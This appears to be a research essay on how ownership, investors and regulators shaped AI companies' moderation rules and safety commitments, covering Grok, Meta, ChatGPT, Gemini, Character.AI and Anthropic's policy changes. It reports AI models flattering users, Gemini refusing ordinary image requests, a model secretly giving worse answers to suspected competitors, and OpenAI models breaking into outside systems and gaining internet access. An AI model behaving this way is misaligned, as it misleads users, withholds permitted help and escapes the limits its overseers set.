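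The company had little commercial reason to stop. Grok's average daily downloads from 1 to 19 January were 72% higher than in the same part of December. xAI also announced a $20 billion funding round on 6 January, so the controversy had not driven its investors away. French prosecutors told American authorities that the controversy might have been created deliberately to raise the companies' value before a stock-market listing, according to eNCA's *French prosecutors suspect Musk encouraged deepfakes row to inflate X value*. No court has ruled on that suspicion. Musk ignored a summons to answer the prosecutors' questions in April.

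The limits reduced the abuse but did not end it. In April 2026 NBC News was still finding sexualised images of people who had not consented, and SpaceX, by then xAI's parent, listed the investigations as a risk in its prospectus. Ofcom's case was still open in October. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) records that X fixed a separate fault in its pornography age checks as soon as Ofcom raised it, which suggests that private contact from a regulator can work faster than a formal ruling.

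The European Commission had not reached a decision by December either. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, notes that none of the three yearly risk reports X produced under the Act mentioned Grok. One rated the spread of child abuse material as a "low risk item". The EU has since banned AI tools for "nudifying" people, though Vergnolle doubts new rules will help if regulators do not enforce the old ones.

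Courts have yet to decide who is responsible for such images. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *xAI's first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible* that xAI sued a South Carolina man in July 2026 for allegedly making child abuse material with Grok. In a class action against xAI, victims argue that the company is responsible. One plaintiff, a minor, alleges that her stepfather used Grok to make more than 7,000 images from a photograph of her at age 11.

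The same lawsuit names Stability AI, a venture-backed developer of image models. According to SC Media's *Class-action lawsuit against X.ai’s Grok tool expands with new plaintiffs* (2026), the victims allege that the company weakened its safeguards after users complained. If that is true, a company can loosen its rules to please customers even if no founder holds most of the votes.

### Meta's AI companions for teenagers

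In August 2025 the Reuters reporter Jeff Horwitz published parts of an internal Meta document, more than 200 pages long, on what the company's chatbots could say. It allowed them to have "romantic or sensual" conversations with children and to help a user argue that Black people are less intelligent than white people. Meta's legal, policy and engineering staff had approved it. Meta confirmed the document was genuine, called the examples mistakes that contradicted its policies, and removed the passages about romance with children after Reuters asked about them.

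The document did not show what Mark Zuckerberg had decided, but more evidence on that came out in January 2026, in a case that New Mexico's attorney general had brought against Meta. Reuters reported that internal documents in the case showed Zuckerberg had approved minors' access to AI companions that safety staff had warned were capable of sexual interactions. According to a summary of a February 2024 meeting, he thought the companions should be less restricted than those staff wanted, and emphasized "choice and non-censorship". He still wanted to block sexually explicit conversations with younger teenagers.

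Engadget's *Mark Zuckerberg was initially opposed to parental controls for AI chatbots* describes another dispute. An employee wrote that colleagues had "pushed hard for parental controls", but that leaders of the AI group had resisted, citing a decision by Zuckerberg.

Zuckerberg wrote none of the published messages, as Storyboard18 noted, so they are evidence of what employees believed he had decided. The state also chose which documents to quote. A Meta spokesperson called the state's account "flawed and inaccurate" and said the company had never meant to allow explicit conversations with minors.

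In October 2025, Meta announced parental controls, which Zuckerberg had reportedly rejected in early 2024. The announcement came after senators had opened an inquiry and the Federal Trade Commission had demanded information from seven companies about chatbots and children. In January 2026, a few weeks before the New Mexico trial, Meta suspended teenagers' access to its AI companions worldwide until a new version with those controls was ready.

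Although Meta depends on advertising, its rules were not strict from the start. The published documents record objections from safety staff but none from advertisers, who could not see the conversations. Since December 2025 Meta has also used what people tell its chatbot to choose the advertisements they see, except on sensitive subjects such as health and religion. Longer conversations now give Meta more information for selling advertising, so it has a reason to make its companions more engaging.

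### Flattery, erotica and advertisements in ChatGPT

OpenAI has both loosened and tightened its rules, often in response to users. On 25 April 2025 it updated GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, and the chatbot began to flatter people absurdly. It praised foolish business plans and congratulated a user who claimed to have stopped taking medication.

OpenAI was unusually open about the mistake. It had trained the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened another part of the training that had limited flattery. Some expert testers thought the model's manner seemed slightly wrong, but users in trials liked it, so OpenAI released it. The company began to withdraw the update three days later and admitted that it should have listened to the testers. The training already rewarded what users liked, so it could make the chatbot more flattering without any request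 from investors.

Some users had grown attached to GPT-4o even without the faulty update. When OpenAI replaced it with GPT-5 in August 2025, subscribers complained so strongly that the company restored it for them within days. Later that month, the parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged their son's suicide. OpenAI denied responsibility but introduced parental controls and made ChatGPT more cautious in conversations about mental health.

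In October 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that the company could now relax its restrictions safely and would allow erotica for verified adults from December. He told critics that OpenAI was not the "moral police of the world" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025, *Sam Altman says OpenAI isn’t the ‘moral police of the world’*). Mustafa Suleyman, the head of AI at Microsoft, said that his company would not offer such a service. Microsoft was OpenAI's largest outside investor, but nothing suggests that Suleyman was trying to influence OpenAI.

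OpenAI twice postponed ChatGPT's "adult mode". According to OECD's *OpenAI Faces Backlash Over ChatGPT 'Adult Mode'* (2026), advisers warned that the feature could encourage unhealthy emotional attachment, and errors in checking ages could have exposed millions of minors to explicit content. OpenAI shelved the plan indefinitely in March 2026. The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026) attributes the decision to opposition from staff, investors and advisers.

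OpenAI gave two reasons for retreating from its NSFW chatbot plans. According to Android Authority's *OpenAI is retreating from its NSFW chatbot plans* (2026), it wanted to study the effects of sexual conversations and emotional attachment before deciding. TechSpot reports that it also wanted to focus on other products, the same reason it gave for closing its video app, Sora, that week. The Grok scandal two months earlier had made the risks of sexual content harder to ignore.

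If investors did object, they pushed OpenAI towards caution, although theories of venture capital predict that investors will encourage risk. OpenAI filed confidentially for a stock-market listing less than three months later, and investors hoping to sell shares to pension funds might not have wanted the prospectus to describe an erotic chatbot. The objections from staff, advisers and investors are enough to explain the decision, though OpenAI's mission structure could have led to the same one.

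While the plan was on hold, OpenAI began testing advertisements in February 2026 with American adults who used ChatGPT for free or on its cheapest subscription. It promised to label the advertisements, keep them separate from answers, and not show them to minors or beside sensitive subjects such as mental health and politics. It also promised that advertisers would not influence answers or see conversations. Altman had called advertising a last resort in 2024, so the need for revenue had evidently changed the company's position.

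OpenAI abandoned erotica about six weeks after the advertisements appeared. Models of advertising-funded networks predict this order of events, but there is no public evidence that advertisers asked OpenAI to abandon it. OpenAI could also have allowed erotica and shown no advertisements in adult conversations.

### Gemini's images of people

Google suspended Gemini's ability to generate images of people in February 2024. Image models had often drawn doctors as white men and cleaners as women, so Google had adjusted Gemini to show a wider range of people. The adjustment also applied where it made no sense, and when asked for German soldiers from 1943, Gemini drew Black and Asian people in Nazi uniforms. It also refused some requests for pictures of white people.

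Google stopped Gemini from making images of people on 22 February, three weeks after launching the feature and within days of the pictures spreading online. Prabhakar Raghavan, a senior vice-president, said that Google had tuned the model to show a range of people without allowing for requests where a range was plainly wrong, and that the model had become more cautious than intended. Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, told staff that the results were "completely unacceptable". Alphabet's share price fell soon afterwards, but Google had already suspended the feature.

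Neither of Alphabet's controlling founders appears to have chosen the original rule or the suspension. Sergey Brin, one of the two, said in March 2024 that Google had "definitely messed up" and blamed a lack of thorough testing. Staff seem to have made the mistake while trying to avoid a different kind of criticism from the one it drew.

Google let Gemini generate images of people again six months later, at first only for paying users. The company still did not allow photorealistic pictures of identifiable people, images of minors, or very violent or sexual scenes. Its newer image models can edit users' own photographs, which makes the limit on real people harder to maintain. Under Google's published guidelines, Gemini is still not supposed to produce pornography or sexual violence, with exceptions for educational, artistic and scientific purposes.

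Written rules did not prevent all abuse at Google either. In December 2025 WIRED reported that users were exchanging tips on getting Gemini and ChatGPT to alter photographs of clothed women to show them in bikinis. Google and OpenAI both said their policies prohibited such misuse. Neither company's chatbot replied publicly beneath strangers' photographs on a large social network, so the abuse was less visible and spread more slowly. Part of the difference between Grok and its competitors may therefore come from product design rather than stricter rules.

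### Character.AI and its youngest users

Character.AI lets people talk to invented characters, some of which behave like friends or romantic partners. Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, two former Google engineers, founded the company in 2021, and venture investors valued it at $1 billion in 2023. It prohibited explicit sexual content but allowed users as young as 13 in the United States.

In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character.AI over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, who had formed an intense attachment to one of its characters. Other families later sued as well. Character.AI denied the allegations and asked the court to dismiss Garcia's case, arguing in part that the chatbot's words were protected speech. In May 2025 a federal judge allowed most of the case to continue, which exposed the company to a trial and to demands for its internal documents.

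Character.AI first added warnings, a separate model for teenagers and reports for parents. In October 2025 it announced that it would end open-ended conversations for users under 18 by 25 November, citing questions from regulators and recent news coverage. California had just passed a law on companion chatbots, and American senators had proposed banning them for minors. In January 2026, Character.AI and Google, which the families had also sued, agreed to settle several of the cases.

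Character.AI said that minors made up less than a tenth of its users, so banning them hurt its business less than the abruptness of the ban might suggest. Its ownership had also changed by then. In August 2024 Google paid a reported $2.7 billion to license Character.AI's technology and rehire its founders, and much of the money went to buying out investors. The venture funds that had hoped for rapid growth had therefore mostly been paid, and had little left to lose, when the company imposed the ban, its strictest rule.

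### Why Claude avoids sex and advertisements

Anthropic prohibits customers from using Claude to produce sexually explicit material, including erotic conversations between adults. It also requires users of its own app to be at least 18. These rules long predate Anthropic's listing, so public shareholders cannot have caused them. They also came before the trust's majority on the board.

In February 2026, as OpenAI prepared to introduce advertisements, Anthropic said that Claude would remain ad-free. It argued that advertising would give a company a reason to have its chatbot steer conversations towards a sale or keep people talking, even when a short answer would serve them better. Its television commercials mocked chatbots that interrupted personal advice with advertisements. Altman called the commercials "clearly dishonest", because OpenAI had promised not to put advertisements inside answers,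 and said that advertising would let people who could not afford a subscription use ChatGPT.

Anthropic's mission may have influenced both rules, but its business customers are a simpler explanation, since they don't want erotica or other companies' advertisements in Claude's replies. Anthropic also had relatively few free users to show advertisements to, so it gave up less revenue than OpenAI would have. It did not rule out changing its mind, and promised to explain its reasons if it did.

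A moderation rule that lost Anthropic many business customers would be a clearer sign that the mission mattered. The company's rules on sex and advertising have not done that.

### How quickly rules changed, and who reversed them

| Decision | Who could impose it | Time until the company reversed or limited it | Pressure beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok's "politically incorrect" instruction | Musk | A few days | Public outrage |
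| Grok's edited images of real people on X | Musk | About a week for the first limit | Outcry, official inquiries; later national blocks and Apple |
| Meta's AI companions for teenagers | Zuckerberg | About five months after the leak | Press, senators, regulators, an approaching trial |
| Flattering GPT-4o update | OpenAI's managers | Three days | Users' complaints |
| Erotica in ChatGPT | OpenAI's managers | Five months, before any release | Staff, advisers and investors |
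| Gemini's images of people | Google's managers | Three weeks after launch | Public ridicule |
| Character.AI's open-ended chats for minors | Its managers | About 13 months after the first lawsuit | Families' lawsuits, regulators, new laws |

Founder control does not seem to have made corrections faster. OpenAI withdrew its flattering update about as quickly as xAI removed its instruction, and Google acted within days of the first widespread complaints. Any company can reverse a change quickly when the fault is public and it has little to lose by fixing it. Meta and Character.AI took much longer to restrict minors, perhaps because that meant giving up users.

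Musk and Zuckerberg, who control their companies, differed from Altman mainly in how easily they could loosen rules. After Musk complained about an answer, xAI changed Grok's instructions within days or weeks. According to employees, Zuckerberg overruled safety staff on teenagers' access. Altman also announced looser rules personally, but colleagues, advisers and investors had five months to object, and the feature never appeared. One episode at each company is little evidence, and OpenAI's plan needed age checks that Grok's prompt edits did not. Still, the pattern fits the idea that founder control leaves fewer people able to stop a change, rather than making a company faster at both loosening and tightening rules.

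Zuckerberg and Musk also used their control differently. Zuckerberg reportedly wanted to keep explicit conversations away from younger teenagers, and Meta eventually withdrew the companions from all teenagers. Musk's xAI kept its sexual companions and left its image tools open wherever the law allowed.

Outside pressure worked best when it threatened something the company needed. Apple could deny Grok access to iPhone users, and a trial could force Meta or Character.AI to reveal internal messages. National regulators had narrower effects, since xAI tied some of its limits to local law and the main British and European cases were still open almost a year later. Customers had mixed effects. People who downloaded Grok in January 2026 rewarded xAI during the scandal, and ChatGPT's users helped end the flattering update but also demanded GPT-4o back.

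Investors appear to have restrained a company in only one of the seven cases, that of ChatGPT's erotica, and advertisers had no clear role in any of them. Unlike the brands that left Twitter, ChatGPT's advertisers cannot see the conversations around their advertisements, so they are likely to complain only after a journalist or a court makes one public.

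## Case histories of safety commitments and releases

Investors played little visible part in most decisions about what chatbots may say. They have a stronger interest in safety commitments, because a promise to stop training or withhold a model puts future sales at risk. If companies weaken such promises when they need money, the changes should cluster around funding rounds and stock-market listings. Anthropic is a good first test because it publishes each version of its main safety commitment and has raised money often.

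### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, before any other developer had a similar safety framework. The policy set danger thresholds that each required stricter safeguards. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described the policy as a promise not to train or release a potentially catastrophic model without "measures that will keep risks below acceptable levels".

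Anthropic dropped that promise in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February 2026. Williams and Freund compared the new policy with the old one in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, written for GovAI, a research institute.

| Subject | Before February 2026 | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards not ready in time | Anthropic would pause training and release | No general promise to pause |
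| Security against theft by hostile states | Required for more capable future models | Recommended for the whole industry |
| AI that automates AI research | Extra duties once a model could replace an entry-level researcher | Extra duties once a model could fit two years of past progress into one |
| Existing protections against chemical and biological misuse | Required | Still required |
| Reporting | Reports on capabilities and safeguards | An overall risk report every three to six months, and a public list of safety goals |

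The earlier promise always had an exception. In 2023 a footnote let Anthropic loosen its limits in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless competitor was about to cause a global catastrophe. The October 2024 version widened the exception to cover any developer about to pass one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Williams and Freund therefore see the change as a shift in where Anthropic starts. It used to begin with strict safeguards, which it could lower if others did not match them, but now begins with looser ones, which it will raise if others do the same or if it has a clear lead.

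Under Version 3.0, Anthropic still commits to delaying any model that could do the work of top research teams until it can make a strong case for the model's safety. This commitment applies only if no competitor is close to building such a model or if every competitor that is close has strong safeguards, so it does not apply when even one close competitor lacks them.

### Anthropic's reasons and the February funding round

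Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the rewrite. First, its tests could no longer show clearly whether a model had passed a threshold. In biology, its models did too well on quick tests for the company to argue that the risk was low, but those tests did not prove that the risk was high. A longer laboratory trial was also inconclusive, and developers have stronger models by the time such trials end. Second, governments had turned towards growth and competitiveness, so Anthropic could not count on laws to hold its competitors to the same standard. Third, one company might not be able to build some safeguards alone. RAND had described security against the most capable state attackers as "currently not possible".

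In the policy, Anthropic argued that if it paused alone, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. Williams and Freund add that a company has a reason not to declare a model dangerous if doing so would require it to pause.

A company that only wanted to keep growing could have given the same reasons. Twelve days before the rewrite, Anthropic raised $30 billion at a $380 billion valuation, in a round led by GIC and the investment firm Coatue (GIC, 2026). *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, a commentary from June 2026, argues that investors who paid such prices expected growth that a pause would interrupt. It points out that Anthropic loosened its policy in steps, each at a higher valuation than the last.

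But Anthropic's valuation was rising throughout this period, so any change to the policy, whether it tightened or loosened it, would have coincided with a higher valuation than the previous change did. Investors also committed the $30 billion while the promise to pause was still in force. They may have known that the promise would soon be dropped, but nobody has published evidence that they asked for the change.

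The timing of an earlier change fits a product deadline better than a funding round. In May 2025, Anthropic narrowed its next security standard, which no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders stealing a model. The company argued that few employees could steal a model and that the main danger was misuse by large numbers of people. It began applying the standard that month, more than two months after its most recent funding round.

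Anthropic's board approves changes to the policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. In February 2026, trust-elected directors were still a minority, so they could not have blocked version 3.0 alone, and there is no public sign that they tried. According to *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, version 3.2 gave the trust new powers to demand an outside review of a risk report and approve the reviewers. By 8 July, Anthropic had reached *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026).

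### Limited releases of Mythos

In April 2026 Anthropic withheld a new model, Claude Mythos, from general sale because it was unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. The company offered the model to selected organisations through a programme called Project Glasswing so they could find and repair such flaws. By June, about 200 organisations in more than 15 countries had access.

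Anthropic kept its best model off the open market without deterring investors, and its valuation rose from $380 billion in February to $965 billion in May. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* suggests that customers and investors reward restraint they can see, such as a restricted release, but not restraint during training, which they can't see. This is close to Hart and colleagues' theory that companies neglect aspects of quality that buyers cannot check. Anthropic may also have limited access to save computing capacity, since an expensive model uses a lot of it.

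On 9 June Anthropic put a related model, Claude Fable 5, on general sale, with filters that passed risky requests to an older, weaker model. A hidden restriction also made Fable 5 give worse answers to people who seemed to be developing a competing frontier model. Outsiders could object only because Anthropic had described the restriction in the model's 319-page documentation, where researchers found it within hours. About a day later, Anthropic apologised and made the restriction visible, but kept it.

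On 12 June the US Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using Fable or Mythos. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it suspended both models worldwide. The suspension lasted 20 days (Parekh, 2026, *‘All Together Now’ in AI*). *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* reports that the government acted after Amazon's chief executive told the White House about a way around Fable's safeguards, and that at least five other companies raised concerns. Katie Moussouris, a security specialist who reviewed the published account, thought the model was working as intended. The government kept its own evidence secret.

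Amazon sells access to Claude through its cloud business and also develops its own models, so it may have acted as a worried supplier, a competitor or a responsible company that had found a flaw. Whatever its motive, Amazon influenced a release through the government. Its Anthropic shares carry no general vote, and the share terms do not cover this kind of influence.

### The delay of November 2026

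Ten days after Anthropic closed its share offering, its chief executive announced that the company was slowing down. Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that stopping AI development was neither possible nor desirable, but that companies should slow down enough to develop it safely. Anthropic had delayed pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which a model learns from an enormous body of text. According to a passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), Anthropic wanted to improve alignment and protection against model theft, and no security incident had prompted the decision.

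Anthropic also paused general release of new frontier models, Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. As an experiment, the company promised to wait 14 days after training each such model before using it for research on making future models more capable.

Anthropic was now doing much of what it had stopped promising in February. In June, *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* had reported that a prediction market put the chance of Anthropic ever pausing under its policy at about 2%, down from roughly a third when the policy was new. Traders could still argue about whether a six-week delay counts as a pause. But Anthropic was more cautious in November than its written commitments alone would have suggested.

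The delay probably did little to slow the arrival of dangerous AI. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) estimated for the AI Futures Project that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, although he thought this slightly too low. The effect is small because Anthropic's staff and existing models can keep improving their methods during the delay, so the next model starts later but with better methods.

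The 14-day wait could matter more because it applies to each new model. Lifland estimated that if Anthropic kept it up throughout the period when AI was rapidly taking over AI research, full automation of that research would come about two weeks later, and automation of nearly all office work about four weeks later. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) used the same group's model and found that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) considered 14 days hopelessly inadequate.

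Amodei described six weeks as "very substantial", since the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. This is compatible with Lifland's estimate, because six weeks could erase Anthropic's lead over a competitor while barely changing when dangerous AI arrives. One reader of StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining other models and would have used the time for later stages of training anyway, which outsiders cannot check.

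Anthropic did not need money at the time. Mowshowitz calculated from its October filing that it already had $131 billion. The offering valued the company at $1.5 trillion (Oreskovic, 2026, *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share*). That month's share sales nearly doubled its cash.

The timing supports two different accounts. Anthropic may have been more careful because it had plenty of money, or it may have waited to announce the delay until investors had paid for their shares. Mowshowitz understood the October filing to mean that Anthropic would, on its own initiative, let outside evaluators work inside the company, but would slow down only if the whole industry did. Someone who relied on that filing would not have expected Anthropic to delay training unless other companies did too. The delay began in November, so managers might have decided on it before shares went on sale on the 19th.

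### OpenAI's two frameworks and two pauses

OpenAI published the second version of its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, two weeks after announcing a $40 billion funding round led by the Japanese investor SoftBank. A new clause allowed OpenAI to relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promised to first confirm that the danger had changed, announce the decision and check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promised to remain more protective than the competitor.

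Anthropic had widened its own exception for competitors six months earlier, so OpenAI's clause may owe more to Anthropic's example, or to competition in general, than to SoftBank. Under a public condition of its investment, SoftBank could invest less if OpenAI failed to restructure by the end of 2025. This put direct pressure on OpenAI over its corporate structure, but not over its safety framework.

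In May 2026 OpenAI published a second, narrower document, the Frontier Governance Framework, to comply with laws in California and the European Union. Not For Private Gain called it "watered-down" and compared it with the Preparedness Framework, which remains in force. The older framework requires OpenAI to stop developing a model that reaches a critical level of danger and to work with outsiders to test models and safeguards. The newer one does not require OpenAI to stop, and it makes outside input optional (OpenAI "may" seek it). It also mostly covers released models, whereas the older framework includes models used only inside the company.

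The law explains the narrower document better than OpenAI's confidential filing for a stock-market listing the following month. A careful lawyer would keep voluntary promises out of a document that California can enforce with fines. Anthropic also has a separate document for legal compliance. Laws meant to make safety commitments binding may therefore encourage companies, whoever owns them, to commit to less.

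On 18 August 2026, OpenAI announced new safeguards and a temporary slowdown in training, after its models had broken into Hugging Face's systems and early tests suggested that its next model, Astra, might be critically dangerous in cyberattacks. Ten days later it restarted its largest training run. OpenAI had promised to update the Preparedness Framework before any model reached the critical level, but by September it had not published the safeguards such a model would need.

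OpenAI paused again from 20 September to 1 October, this time stopping training and evaluation of its most capable models. It explained in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) that a research model had gained limited access to the internet.

OpenAI was losing money and preparing to list its shares at the time of both pauses, so a need for capital does not always make a company less cautious. However, each pause followed a failure, and another incident just before a listing might have frightened investors more than a short delay. If so, pausing also served investors' interests.

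### Late documents and new rules at four other companies

Google pays for its AI work from its own profits, but it has published safety information late. It released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 without a model card, the document in which a developer describes a model's tests and limitations. It published a short one about three weeks later. Google had promised governments that it would publish reports on important new models, and 60 British parliamentarians later accused it of breaking that promise. The company regarded the March release as experimental. Hurrying to compete with OpenAI could explain the delay, but lack of money cannot, given Alphabet's profits.

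xAI was later still. In February 2025 it published a draft safety framework that applied only to future models, and promised a final version within three months. It missed that deadline. On 9 July it released Grok 4 without a model card, about a week after news that it had raised $10 billion in shares and loans. The final framework and the model card appeared on 20 August. xAI needed far more outside money than Google did, but former employees' accounts of Elon Musk's hostility to safety measures offer another explanation.

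Meta became more cautious about publishing its models' weights. In July 2024 Mark Zuckerberg argued that publishing weights made AI safer because many people could examine the models. A year later he wrote that Meta would have to be careful about which models it published, and in April 2026 it kept the weights of its new Muse Spark model private. The change reduced the risk of misuse, but it also stopped competitors from copying Meta's work for free.

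Microsoft published a draft code of conduct for its own models on 14 September 2026 and invited comments for six weeks. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) reports that under the code, Microsoft's models must never resist correction or shutdown, expand their role without permission, adopt goals that nobody gave them, or hide their reasoning from human auditors. The paper supports these rules but notes that they do not specify who at Microsoft can shut a model down. Microsoft gives up fewer sales by promising that its models will behave well than it would by promising to withhold them, so the draft is weak evidence of how much revenue Microsoft's shareholders would sacrifice for safety.

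### Safety decisions and financing dates

| Date | Decision | Direction | Nearest financing event |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Anthropic publishes its first policy | Stricter | Amazon announced an investment of up to $4 billion six days later |
| March 2025 | Google releases Gemini 2.5 Pro before its model card | Looser | No outside money needed |
| April 2025 | OpenAI adds its clause on competitors | Looser | $40 billion round two weeks earlier |
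| May 2025 | Anthropic narrows its security standard | Looser | Funding round ten weeks earlier |
| July 2025 | xAI releases Grok 4 without a model card | Looser | $10 billion in shares and loans about a week earlier |
| February 2026 | Anthropic drops its promise to pause | Looser, with more reporting | $30 billion round 12 days earlier |
| April 2026 | Anthropic restricts Mythos | Stricter | Google committed up to $40 billion the same month |
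| May 2026 | OpenAI publishes its narrower framework | Looser | Filed for a listing the next month |
| August and September 2026 | OpenAI twice pauses some of its work | Stricter | Preparing for a listing |
| September 2026 | Microsoft publishes its draft code | Stricter, but not final | No outside money needed |
| November 2026 | Anthropic delays pretraining | Stricter | Share offering closed ten days before the announcement |

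Companies often loosened their safety commitments around the time they raised money, but they also tightened them at such times. Anthropic made its first and strongest promise within a week of the announcement of Amazon's investment. Google, which needed no outside money, was among the companies that published late.

AI companies raise money so often that some policy changes will inevitably fall close to a financing by coincidence. Anthropic announced or completed four large financings between September 2025 and November 2026. A policy change on a random date in those 15 months would have had about a 43% chance of falling within 30 days of one of them.

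The date of a funding round is also a poor measure of how much a company needs money. The need is greatest in the months before a round, when cash is running down and investors can still refuse, and lowest just after the money arrives. Anthropic's February round had already closed when the company dropped its promise to pause. Its managers may have been thinking about the next round, but that could be true on almost any date.

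The February change fits the theory of amoral drift, since employees' shareholdings and Anthropic's dependence on suppliers were both growing. Both were still growing in November, when the company became more cautious in practice, although it did not restore its old promise.

### Competitors that nobody can slow

Executives mostly blame competition. On 12 September 2026 Amodei called on the whole industry to slow down, and by that night the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind had publicly agreed, according to Parekh. Rosenbacke and colleagues write that each company can slow its own work but not anyone else's, so one that pauses could lose its position without making the world safer. In July, 1,386 people at AI companies had already asked the US government, in *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), to support an international effort to develop ways of slowing the whole industry together.

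Agreement among such differently owned companies is evidence that ownership is not the main obstacle. Musk could slow Grok's development even if other shareholders objected, yet he too endorsed Amodei's call, saying "Dario is right".

Blaming competitors for the race is also convenient for executives who want to win it. OpenAI paused twice without waiting for an industry agreement, and Anthropic later delayed a model, so a company can slow down a little on its own. Competition may shorten pauses more than it prevents them.

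Financial interests could still affect who supports a slowdown. Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, had publicly disagreed with the idea two days before Amodei's essay. Nvidia sells chips to AI developers, so it profits when all of them expand. Huang may sincerely believe that slowing down is a mistake, but a general pause would also reduce Nvidia's sales. Developers would at least be protected from losing ground to one another.

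Anthropic's record doesn't fit well with the idea that companies loosen their commitments when they fall behind. It dropped its promise to pause in the same month that GIC described it as the market leader in enterprise AI. It delayed pretraining after a third quarter in which, by Mowshowitz's account, it had struggled against OpenAI. Fear of falling behind may matter more than being behind. In version 3.0, Anthropic acknowledged that the situation it feared, pausing while careless competitors went ahead, had not yet happened.

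### The Pentagon as a customer

The strongest documented pressure on Anthropic came from the US government, which was also its customer. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude without the company's restrictions. Anthropic refused to allow mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons, and negotiations collapsed in late February 2026, the same week version 3.0 appeared.

Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a designation the government had previously reserved for foreign adversaries. President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* reports that Anthropic lost a $200 million contract and told a court that billions of dollars of its 2026 revenue were at risk. Within hours of Trump's order, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon.

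Anthropic sued and kept its restrictions. In March, a federal judge in California blocked the designation and the orders, and the court later found that the government had unconstitutionally retaliated against Anthropic for its speech. But in September, a federal appeals court voted two to one to uphold a second designation, made under a different law. That ruling still stood in November 2026, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer (*Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*, November 2026).

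No shareholder has publicly made a threat on this scale. Anthropic's refusal is evidence that it doesn't give up commitments whenever they cost money. However, it had just raised $30 billion and could afford to lose a $200 million contract more easily than a poorer company. The refusal also impressed some customers and prospective employees. In the same week, Anthropic withdrew a promise about training while defending limits on use, so a company's firmness about one kind of commitment doesn't reliably predict its firmness about another.

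Google made the opposite choice without pressure from outside investors. In February 2025 it removed a 2018 promise not to develop AI for weapons or for surveillance that violated international norms. Its executives cited global competition in AI and argued that democracies should lead. Trusts, foundations and founder votes limit the power of shareholders but not that of the government, which is a large potential customer for every American developer.

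### Computing bills that fall due anyway

Long-term contracts for computing capacity push companies to keep growing, regardless of who controls them. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite an estimate by The Information, a technology news site, that Anthropic signed up to $517 billion of computing agreements in the eleven months to August 2026. In October, Mowshowitz put its total commitments at roughly $800 billion. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter was $16.8 billion. At that rate, the total equals almost 12 years of revenue.

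The Trillion-Dollar Pause lists Anthropic's commitments as more than $100 billion to Amazon over ten years and a reported $200 billion to Google over five years from 2027. Anthropic expects its revenue to grow, but it must earn more each year to meet these bills, and a delay to a new model would also delay the sales expected from it. A trust, a founder or a pension fund in charge of the company would face the same contracts. OpenAI has similar obligations, and in November 2025 Altman put them at about $1.4 trillion over eight years.

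A company that delays training can use its rented chips to serve customers or do other research. That may be one reason Anthropic was able to postpone pretraining. Withholding a finished model is harder, because the company has already paid to train it and earns nothing from general sales. Computing contracts are therefore likely to put more pressure on companies to release finished models than to avoid short training delays.

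The contracts are not entirely separate from ownership, since more patient owners might have signed smaller ones. Amazon and Google, for example, gain both when Anthropic rents more of their chips and when its shares rise. At Alphabet and Meta, a delayed model would hurt returns but would not make it hard to pay for data centres.

### Records that could show the cause

Anthropic's published changelogs record what changed in its policy, but not who asked for each change or what the board heard beforehand. If dated drafts showed that staff wrote version 3.0 before the February funding talks began, they would rule out those talks as the cause. A message in which an investor asked Anthropic to drop the promise to pause would be strong evidence of investor influence, especially if managers had previously planned to keep the promise.

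The most useful document on the November delay would be the minutes of the meeting at which managers or directors approved it. If they decided in October but announced the delay only after the offering, that would suggest Anthropic worried about investors' reaction. If managers first proposed the delay after 20 November, they could not have concealed it from people who bought shares in the offering, but Amodei's account that the delay ran from November makes this later date less likely. Internal forecasts would show how much revenue managers expected to lose, and records of the trust's advice would show whether the trust had asked for more time.

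Researchers could also study funding rounds that fail for reasons outside the company's control, as Bernstein did with stock-market listings. If a slump forced OpenAI to postpone its listing while Anthropic had plenty of cash, they could check whether OpenAI then loosened its commitments more than Anthropic did. Two companies would be too few for a statistical test, but at least neither would have caused the slump.

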